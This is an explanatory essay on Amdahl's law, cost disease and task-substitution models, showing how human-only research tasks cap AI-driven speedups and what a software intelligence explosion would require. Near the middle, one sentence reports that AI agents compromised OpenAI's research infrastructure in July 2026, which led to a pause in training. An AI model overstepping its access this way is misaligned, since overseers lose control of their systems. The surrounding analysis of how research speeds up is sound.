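# How far research can speed up when some tasks stay human: Amdahl's law and AI-assisted research

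## What Amdahl's law says and how it applies to research

According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become. Engineers first used the rule for machines with many processors. AI researchers and companies now apply it to their own work, because AI systems do much of the coding and experimenting while people still make many of the decisions.

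In a typical AI research project, someone chooses a question, designs an experiment to answer it, writes the code, runs it, interprets the output and decides what to do next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of the tasks in American occupations. The breakdown has six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective, but few people dispute that AI helps more with some steps than others. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) find the same unevenness across the sciences. AI tools for designing things, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, are strong, while tools for generating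 questions offer subtler help.

### The 1967 argument and the formula

In a short conference paper, Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued that sequential work limits how much parallel processors can speed up a computer (Amdahl, 1967). He was responding to designers who held that single processors had reached their limits and that the future lay in connecting many of them. About 40% of the instructions in real production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors could not speed it up. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might halve the fraction, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. If it were halved to 20% of the original work, a machine that did everything else instantly would still need a fifth of the original time. Amdahl put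 the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate, and concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

The paper contains no equations. Amdahl's successors built the formula later, as Végh (2017) notes in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*. In the form most useful for research it reads:

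**overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)**

Here f is the share of the original time that does not speed up, and s is the task speedup, or how many times faster the remaining tasks get done. If the original time is 1, the part that does not speed up still takes f, and the rest, which used to take 1 − f, now takes (1 − f)/s. The new total time is the sum of the two, and dividing the old time by the new gives the formula for the overall speedup. As s grows without limit, (1 − f)/s approaches 0 and the overall speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/f.

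In research, f is the human-only share, the fraction of working time that goes to tasks AI cannot do. Végh calls it a common misconception to count instructions instead of time, and adds that the law holds for any activity that people can partly split up, even one that has nothing to do with computers. A count of automated research tasks can therefore mislead. If AI could do 59 of 60 tasks, but the last one took a third of the working time, the work could speed up at most threefold.

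Suppose a project takes 100 working days, of which 10 are human-only. AI then makes the other 90 days of work ten times faster, so that they take 9 days. The project now takes 19 days, an overall speedup of 5.3. With a hundredfold task speedup the 90 days shrink to 0.9, the project takes 10.9 days, and the overall speedup is 9.2. If the AI part became instant, the 10 human days would remain, and the project would run exactly ten times faster than before. Lower human-only shares give higher ceilings:

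| Human-only share (of time) | Overall speedup at 10× task speedup | At 100× task speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The size of the human-only share matters more as AI gets better. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% less than doubles the overall speedup when AI makes the other tasks ten times faster, but multiplies it by more than five when AI makes them a hundred times faster. The human days also make up a growing share of the project's length. In the example, they rise from 10% at the start to 53% after the tenfold task speedup and 92% after the hundredfold one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use AI, also predicts that the least automatable tasks will take a growing share of researchers' effort.

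The formula assumes a project of fixed size. Gustafson (1988) made a well-known objection to this assumption in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, which reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The speedups were for three simulations in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial, and Amdahl's formula would have allowed only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the old problem faster, and that the serial part hardly grows with the problem.

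Researchers with cheap AI labour behave similarly. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists the job among those that nobody would otherwise have done. Whether such work speeds up research beyond Amdahl's limit depends on its value. Ten times as many experiments on the same few well-chosen questions may bring much less than ten times the progress. Economists model this by letting tasks partly replace one another.

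AI can also increase the human part of the work, because more output can mean more for people to check. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose. If checking added five human days to the 100-day project above, the ceiling would drop from 10 to 6.7.

### One task, one researcher, a whole field

Claims about AI speedups often conflate how much faster a single task gets done, how much more a researcher produces, and how much faster a field or a company's research as a whole advances. The gain is usually smaller for the researcher than for the task, and smaller still for the field or company.

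In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the median respondent reported doing tasks three times faster with AI. But the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people spend more time on tasks that AI speeds up, even when those tasks are less valuable. For example, a researcher may now build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long, even though the project has little need for it. These figures are self-reported, and METR has reason to distrust them because people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

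Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect of faster coding at all three levels. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI did nothing for the other half, and that extra code could partly make up for a shortage of other work. Under those assumptions, a researcher's output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level. For the company as a whole, the estimate is about 1.8 times, because research also depends on chips for experiments. Amdahl's formula is stricter and would limit a researcher's gain to at most 2 times, since half the time is unaffected by AI.

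The eightfold figure is unreliable because AI may write more lines of code for the same function, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. So 8, 4, 2.8 and 1.8 can all describe the same company in the same half-year, though the 4 is based on people's own impressions.

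A field has bottlenecks that no individual researcher sees in full. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists several in biology, including legal agreements over data, approvals for access to protected genomes, the years it takes to train a scientist, and peer review, and argues that AI currently improves almost none of them. Alexander's *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* argues that if AI makes research output easy enough to produce, the bottleneck may soon lie outside research production, in deciding which findings deserve attention and belief. AI research has fewer of these institutional delays than biology, but it has slow steps of its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

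### A ceiling is not a halt

Research that has reached its ceiling is still fast, but it has stopped accelerating. With a human-only share of 10%, a field at the ceiling does every year what used to take ten years. Better AI no longer raises that pace, because the only work left to speed up is work that AI does not do.

In the worked example, the overall speedup rises from 1 to 5.3 to 9.2 as the task speedup rises from 1 to 10 to 100. Anyone measuring progress during those years would see it accelerate, and could easily miss that the speedup will later level off. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with chips and human staff held fixed, so a temporary rise in the growth rate does not qualify. In his model, as in Amdahl's formula, a fixed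 human-only share limits how much research gets done even when AI labour is unlimited. He also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. If that is right, progress in a field that has reached this limit would gradually slow, though from a much higher rate than before.

### Why direction-setting and judging results are the usual candidates

Two kinds of work are often described as the part that stays human. Direction-setting means choosing which problems, ideas and experiments to pursue, and when to drop them. Judging results means deciding whether a finding, a piece of code or an experiment can be trusted, and what it means. Researchers call skill at both "research taste".

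In the 1980s, the software engineer Frederick Brooks applied reasoning similar to Amdahl's to programming. In *No Silver Bullet*, he asked whether any new tool could make programmers ten times more productive. He argued that object-oriented programming, then a promising new way of organizing programs, could do so only if the unnecessary work it removed made up nine-tenths of the total, and he doubted that it did. He thought the hard part of building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

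Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, turns this intuition into a model of people working with AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Liang splits a task into small decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants in routine decisions, but the person has to specify it in novel ones and then inspect at least some of the output. Both kinds of work grow in proportion to the size of the task, so a better agent lowers the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that much of this result follows directly from the assumptions. Automatic checks, such as software tests or machine-checkable proofs, could remove most of the inspection. An agent that learned what its user wanted during a task could also reduce the need to specify it, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to fail.

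The way companies train AI systems also affects which tasks the systems learn to do well. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This works best where a computer can check the answer. In an analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. Choosing a research direction is an extreme case, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then the answer may be unclear.

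AI companies describe their own work in similar terms. Anthropic says humans are, for now, better at picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to abandon an approach. It describes setting direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that means a share of time, the maximum speedup would be somewhere between 11 and 100 times, a range too wide to be very useful. The figure also leaves out judging results, and Anthropic gives no measurement to support it. The company suspects that research taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

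### Tasks AI cannot do and tasks people keep

People still do some research tasks because AI does them badly, and others because they want to or because nobody has handed them over yet. The reason doesn't change the speedup that Amdahl's formula gives, because a day of human work takes a day either way. However, a better model can take over tasks that earlier models did badly, while tasks that people keep by choice will move to AI only when someone decides to hand them over.

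The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave an example of a role that people had kept unnecessarily. He had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, but an AI agent working overnight found adjustments he had missed. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever success can be measured objectively, The Decoder reported in *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

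Others want people to stay involved in research. In Kellogg Insight's *AI's perfection problem*, Ottino and Uzzi worry that fully automated science would produce more output but explore the unexpected less. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company says it will automate further only if it can preserve human control. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Models that were better at research would not have shortened that delay and might well have lengthened it.

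How much AI can speed up research therefore depends on the size of the human-only share and whether it shrinks as AI improves. If the share stays at 10%, research can move at most ten times as fast as before, but if it halves every year, the maximum speedup doubles every year.

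## How the ceiling depends on whether tasks can replace one another

In real research, tasks can partly replace one another, whereas Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed project. A team can try many ideas if its ideas are mediocre but it has plenty of computing power, or think harder before each run if computing power is scarce.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so extra work on one is useless without more of the others. Between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps, but only up to a limit, because every task remains essential. At 1 or above, enough work on some tasks can raise output indefinitely, even if work on the others stays the same. For a fixed human-only share, σ determines how far the ceiling lies above Amdahl's.

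### Cost disease and weak links

In 1967, the year of Amdahl's paper, the economist William Baumol described a similar limit for whole economies. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Economists call this the cost disease. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat proportionally more, so they spend more of their money on services like nursing, which still takes as much time as before. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may then depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

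They built the idea into a model in which the economy's output comes from many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, with σ below 1. They applied the same structure to research, where the tasks include analysing data and sequencing genomes, and the output is new ideas. If the automated share of tasks stays fixed while machines become more plentiful, the number of researchers eventually limits the flow of ideas. A one-off rise in the automated share helps, because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate if ideas get harder to find.

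Aghion and colleagues also give a reason to think that σ is below 1. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be essential, and accumulating more machines would make growth explode, even without further automation. Economies have accumulated machines for two centuries without such an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the essential tasks "weak links". If every task but one were done in infinite quantity, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. They cite computers as evidence. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even as its use grew enormously, as one would expect with σ below 1.

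Jones and Tonetti also estimated what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This is a historical version of keeping the human-only share of tasks fixed. The estimate is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated and when, and because it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of their preferred 0.3.

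### Deriving the ceiling

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research itself. The model uses four quantities:

- α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The human-only share f is therefore 1 − α. Tadepalli weights tasks by how long they take a person, so both are shares of working time.
- L is the amount of human research labour.
- X is effective compute, the AI labour that a stock of chips supplies, counted in researcher-equivalents.
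- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli takes to be between 0 and 1.

If r is the amount of work that goes into a task, total research output R is a kind of average:

**R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))**

When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so the tasks that get the least work affect R the most. Without AI, it is best to spread people evenly, so every task gets L and R = L.

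Now suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks and that AI labour is plentiful. People do best to leave those tasks entirely and spread themselves over the human-only ones, which get L/(1 − α) each. With a human-only share of 10%, that is ten times as much human work per task as before. AI puts X/α into each of its own tasks. Research output becomes:

**R = [α(X/α)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)(L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

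To find the ceiling, let X grow without limit. A growing number raised to a negative power shrinks towards zero, so the AI term vanishes and only the human term is left. Inside the brackets, the powers of (1 − α) combine to (1 − α)^(1/σ). The outer exponent turns this into (1 − α)^(1/(σ−1)) and turns the power of L back into L, which gives:

**ceiling on R = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))**

Dividing by L, the output without AI, gives a maximum speedup of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). When σ = 0, this ceiling is 1/f, as in Amdahl's law. Below the ceiling, the two models give slightly different speedups, because in Amdahl's the parts of a project run one after another, while in Tadepalli's people and AI systems work at the same time.

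Take α = 90%. At σ = 0 the ceiling is 10. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the exponent is 1/0.39, or about 2.56, and the ceiling is about 367. Reaching it would take unlimited AI labour. If effective compute is 100 times human labour, the AI term in the formula is 0.044 and the human term is 0.023 (with L set to 1). Their sum is 0.067, and raising it to the power −1.56 gives a speedup of about 68. The same calculation for other values, still with a human-only share of 10% of working time, gives:

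| σ | AI labour 10× human labour | 100× | 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |

When AI labour is only ten times human labour, σ hardly matters, because research output cannot exceed the total of human and AI labour. σ makes a large difference only when AI labour is abundant. Someone who trusts σ = 0.61 should therefore not expect research to run hundreds of times faster until AI labour is well over a hundred times human labour.

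R also measures the amount of research done, which may differ from the progress made. Tadepalli allows for teams duplicating one another's work, so that twice the research brings less than twice the progress. For example, if progress rose with the square root of research, a hundredfold increase in research would speed up progress tenfold.

The model also leaves out the chips that experiments run on, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lists as a possible bottleneck alongside human labour. The ceilings in the table reflect only the shortage of people, so a shortage of chips could hold research well below them.

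### Moving people, and Gustafson's bigger problems

The ceiling of 367 is the product of two gains. Moving everyone onto the human-only tasks gives a factor of 10, and using AI work to make up for scarce human work gives a further factor of about 37. The factor of 10 depends on the assumption that any researcher can do any task equally well. A laboratory whose programmers are poor at choosing research directions would gain less.

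In Jones and Tonetti's simplest calculation, nobody changes jobs, so the only gain is from substitution, (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)). If AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, output would rise by half at σ = 0.5, and by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) instead lets managers move a research budget freely between people and machines. In that model, infinitely good machines that account for a third of research spending make progress 2.25 times as fast at σ = 0.5, compared with 1.5 times if the budget is not reallocated. If AI did only half of the machines' work, and microscopes, buildings and the like stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

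Gustafson's objection, that people use a faster machine to take on a bigger problem, fits into the same framework. Suppose that in the 100-day project with 10 human-only days, the other 90 days now yield ten times as much work. The project then completes 910 days' worth of work in 100 days, 9.1 times as much as before. With a hundredfold task speedup it would complete about 90 times as much, and the total keeps growing with the speedup, without a ceiling.

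This sum counts every extra day of AI work at full value, as if AI work could replace human work perfectly. Amdahl's formula gives 5.3 for the same project. As Benjamin Jones points out, the formula is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 when everyone stays in the same job. The ceiling is the same with σ = 0 if people can move freely between jobs. If the tasks had to come in fixed proportions and nobody moved, the extra AI work would be worth nothing. Gustafson's reasoning therefore suits most research less well than it suits a physics simulation, where the purpose of a bigger machine is a finer grid.

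### What evidence there is on σ

Tadepalli writes that "no estimate of σ exists" for substitution between human and AI labour across research tasks. Economic models of AI have used values of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, all based on how easily firms in the wider economy replace workers with equipment. With a human-only share of 10%, those values put the ceiling at 100, 367 and about 1,070 respectively.

There is a good argument that these values are too high. When equipment gets cheaper, firms use more of it for the tasks it already does and also automate new tasks. Estimates from the wider economy include both responses, while σ in the task model should include only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat such estimates, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper limit and choose 0.3, which lowers the ceiling to 27.

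The most direct evidence about research comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which Benjamin Jones summarizes. They estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that σ was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they compared research by different people, so their result may not apply when AI does some tasks and people do others.

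Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Counting all research compute, they estimated 2.58, which means that chips can easily make up for missing researchers. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments needed at the frontier, they estimated −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither can replace the other. The answer depends on whether researchers can still learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. The chips in these data ran experiments and trained models, so the estimates bear only indirectly on AI systems doing researchers' work.

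Benjamin Jones also proposes informally checking whether a field began advancing much faster after one of its important research tasks became vastly faster. The matrix inversion for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, which suggests a low σ.

The combined evidence supports a σ below 1 fairly well but doesn't narrow down the value much. The ceiling for a 10% human-only share varies by a factor of 40 between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.67.

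### Why AI work might or might not stand in for human work

One reason to expect some substitution is that cheap experiments can make up for poor choices of what to try. Suppose a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work 30% of the time. Three tries give about a 66% chance of at least one success. A researcher whose ideas work only 5% of the time needs 21 tries for the same chance. If AI cuts the cost of the second researcher's tries to a seventh, both have the same chance of success on the same budget.

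People can also drop work that was never essential. A team may hold a long planning meeting before every experiment because each experiment takes a month. If experiments take an hour, the team can skip most of the meetings and learn from the results instead. Some of the human-only time in today's projects is like this, so a human-only share measured from how researchers spend their days may overstate how much human time research needs.

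However, 21 tries help only if someone can tell which one worked, and thousands of unreliable results do not add up to a reliable one. Some choices may also have no substitute. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Some number of them would if quantity could always replace quality. Charles Jones (2026) similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

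These arguments are compatible because they concern different tasks. Extra experiments can replace some skill at choosing research directions, but they replace very little of the work of judging results and may add to it. A single σ for all of research doesn't capture this difference.

### The cost of checking AI output

In Tadepalli's model, a task that AI can do takes no human time at all. In practice people often have to check the result. Suppose that checking takes a fraction v of the time the task originally took a person. Even with instant AI, people then spend f on the human-only tasks and (1 − f)v on checking, so with tasks in fixed proportions the ceiling becomes:

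**ceiling = 1 / (f + (1 − f)v)**

With f = 5% and v = 10%, human time is 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original, and the ceiling is 6.9 instead of 20. Nearly two thirds of the remaining human time is spent on checking. Cutting the human-only share f from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling only to 9.2, while cutting the checking time v from 10% to 1% would raise it to 16.8. Even if the human-only share fell to zero, the ceiling could not exceed 1/v, which is 10 here.

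One might hope that substitution between tasks would restore the higher ceilings, but it does so only slightly. Much of the gain in Tadepalli's model comes from AI doing far more work than people did before, and all the extra work needs checking too. If people must spend a fraction v on each unit of AI work, the ceiling in the model becomes:

**ceiling = [f + (1 − f)v^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))**

When σ = 0, this formula reduces to the checking formula above. With a human-only share of 10% and σ = 0.61, the ceiling is 367 without checking, but falls to 35 at v = 1% and 7.1 at v = 10%. Speedups in the hundreds therefore require AI output that people can use with almost no checking.

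### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Gustafson's way around the ceiling works only if the human part of a project stays roughly the same size as the project grows. Liang assumes the opposite. For a task of E decisions, a fraction ν (nu) of them novel, Liang divides human effort H into four parts, which are specifying what the agent cannot guess, checking its output, correcting its errors and splitting the task into pieces:

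**H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E**

Here ν stands for the effort of specifying, and the three c's are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and splitting up. Liang makes five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent of one another.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction does not change with the size of the task.
- Checking means inspecting some fixed fraction of the output.
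- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Errors add to the human work because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and at 95% the chance is below 1%. A person therefore has to step in at regular intervals.

Liang concludes that if any of the four terms in the formula is above zero, human effort grows in direct proportion to E. Only when all four are zero can the person hand over the whole task for a small, fixed effort. There is no middle regime in which better agents make effort grow with the task but more slowly, for example with its square root.

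Human effort per decision can still fall smoothly. In Liang's simulations, it drops from 1.05 to 0.45 to 0.06 as the agent guesses 0%, 60% and 99% of what the person wants. A person working alone would spend about 1 per decision, so at 99% the person does about one-seventeenth as much work. Liang chose all the inputs, so the simulations only illustrate the assumptions.

The model is also easiest to challenge on its assumptions. The effort of specifying a task can grow more slowly than the task if one high-level instruction settles many smaller decisions, as when a researcher asks for the same experiment on fifty datasets. Fast enough learning during a task would make that effort grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang notes that automatic tests would not reduce it, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell the agent what the person wanted. The model also assumes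 that people know what they want, which makes it underestimate human effort. In exploratory research, people often find out what they want only by reacting to results, so they stay involved throughout.

Adding people can shorten a project even when total human effort keeps growing with the project's size. Liang extends the model to teams by assuming that each extra person adds coordination work, and more of it when agents produce more output for the others to absorb. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents multiply each person's output by ten. Human effort per decision falls tenfold, but the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, because the smaller team still has to fit all its output together.

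## How fast the human share must shrink for progress to keep accelerating

The ceilings so far assume that the human-only share stays the same. AI research can shrink that share by producing models that do tasks earlier models could not. Each fall in the share raises the ceiling, and faster research may bring the next fall sooner. But later improvements tend to take more work than earlier ones, so this loop may not keep progress accelerating.

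### Tadepalli's feedback loop

Tadepalli combines the task model from the last section with a standard economic account of how technology improves. A is the level of AI technology, an index without natural units, and R is research output, as before. Technology improves at the speed:

**dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which has to keep rising if progress is to keep accelerating:

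**growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β**

The exponent λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling research only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling technology halves the growth rate unless research output rises to compensate.

Ideas get harder to find partly because each one can be found only once. For example, AI researchers once got an easy improvement by removing duplicated text from their training data, and that gain is now used up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that other fields have had the same experience, with computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needing far more researchers to keep progress going at the same rate. In Tadepalli's model, growth would slow year after year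 with a fixed number of researchers and no help from AI.

Better AI technology raises research output in two ways. It shrinks the human-only share, counted here in working time, and it makes AI labour cheaper, so that the same chips supply more effective compute:

**human-only share = A^(−μ)**

**effective compute = c × Z × A^η**

Z is the stock of chips, which Tadepalli holds fixed along with the number of human researchers, and c is a constant. The exponents μ (mu) and η (eta) determine how strongly each quantity responds to better technology. At μ = 1, each doubling of technology halves the human-only share, for example from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, so the share approaches zero but never reaches it.

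### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

Two limits apply to research output in this model. It cannot exceed the total amount of human and AI labour, and it cannot exceed the ceiling that the human-only tasks impose, which the last section derived for a fixed share. As technology improves, the total labour eventually grows like A^η and the ceiling like A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output follows whichever grows more slowly. To keep progress accelerating, it must grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of ideas, which requires both of the following:

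**efficiency condition: λη > β**

**capability condition: λμ > (1−σ)β**

If AI gets much cheaper to run but learns new tasks slowly, only the efficiency condition holds. Laboratories soon have more AI labour than they can use well, and research output settles near the ceiling. The ceiling rises as AI learns new tasks, but too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, so growth slows, which is a form of Baumol's cost disease.

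The capability condition alone also fails to produce an explosion. If AI learns new tasks quickly but hardly gets cheaper to run, about the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Even if AI could do 99.9% of the work, there would be little more total labour than before, just as a company gains no staff when its employees learn one another's jobs.

If, for example, λ and β are both 1, research output, and therefore effective compute, must at least double each time technology doubles. The human-only share must then halve if σ = 0, but at σ = 0.61 a fall of 24% is enough, because plentiful AI work can make up for some of the missing human work. If the share fell by only 10% per doubling of technology, it would still approach zero, and the ceiling would rise without limit. But at σ = 0.61 the ceiling would rise by only 31% per doubling, less than the 100% needed, and growth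 would eventually slow.

In this model, whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on how fast the human-only share falls, not on reaching a particular level. Progress can keep accelerating from a share of 40% if the share falls fast enough, but it cannot keep accelerating if the share stays at 1%.

The level at which the share stops shrinking still determines how fast research can go. A share stuck at 0.1% allows a speedup of a thousand times at σ = 0 and almost 50 million times at σ = 0.61. Shortages of chips, data or electricity would probably hold research back long before it reached such a limit. So although the speedup has a limit only if the share stops shrinking, that limit may matter little in practice if the share stops at a tiny value.

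If both conditions hold, technology in Tadepalli's equations becomes infinite within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) gives a reason not to take this literally. It shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip around the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Growth would still be dramatic if it were faster than exponential but never became infinite.

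### From time horizons to the human-only share

Tadepalli infers the fall in the human-only share from METR's measurements of time horizons, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of when AI took over each one. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer, so the human-only share is the fraction of research hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

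How much the human share falls as the horizon grows depends on how research hours are spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes the long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). A larger k means very long tasks take up less of the time.

He estimates k from the tasks in METR's test suite that people have completed under timed conditions, and gets 1.31. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work and leaves 40%. If tasks longer than eight hours took up 30% of research time, those longer than 16 hours would take up 12%, and those longer than 32 hours about 5%.

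The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about 2.8 doublings a year. If each doubling cut the human-only share by 60%, the share would fall by 92% a year. However, part of the growth in horizons came from training models on more chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without extra chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, and that part alone would cut the share by 69% a year. A share of 50% would drop to about 16% after one year and 5% after two.

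### How fast the share needs to fall

The leading laboratories' headcounts have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and Tadepalli treats this as the growth in research that kept progress steady while ideas got harder to find. If staff and chips stop growing, AI has to supply the same growth in research, so the ceiling has to rise at least 2.4-fold a year. That requires the human-only share to fall each year by a factor of at least 2.4^(1−σ).

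Capability returns express the comparison as a single number, equal to λμ/((1−σ)β). They count how many times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles, and they must exceed 1. The table includes σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer:

| σ | Yearly fall needed in the human-only share | Estimated yearly fall | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 69% | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 69% | 1.92 |
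| 0.61 | 29% | 69% | 3.45 |

At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the human share falls much faster than it must for progress to keep accelerating. The estimated fall is large enough even at σ = 0.

The margin at σ = 0 is thin. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every 196 days. At that rate, better software would reduce the human-only share by 54% a year, just short of the 58% needed. The result is even more sensitive to k. Tadepalli fits the Pareto distribution to tasks longer than four hours, but starting at one hour instead gives k = 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon then automates only 30% of the remaining work. The human-only share would then fall by 37% a year, which is enough at σ = 0.61 but not at 0.3. With both the slower trend and the lower k, it would fall by 27% a year, slightly too slow even at σ = 0.61.

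Tadepalli also drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of draws, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Efficiency returns, which equal λη/β, are closer to the threshold. They measure how fast AI gets cheaper to run at fixed performance, relative to how fast research grows. The central estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not get cheaper fast enough, and in 7% the reverse happened. If the calibration is right, a shortage of AI labour is more likely to stop the acceleration than the human-only share is.

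The 1.07 comes from four estimates of efficiency progress that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to a study of falling prices for openly available models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that study implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year. The rest goes to three studies of training costs, one of which implies only about 9% a year. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning all the other inputs together. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws, and that such noisy historical data cannot support a precise probability.

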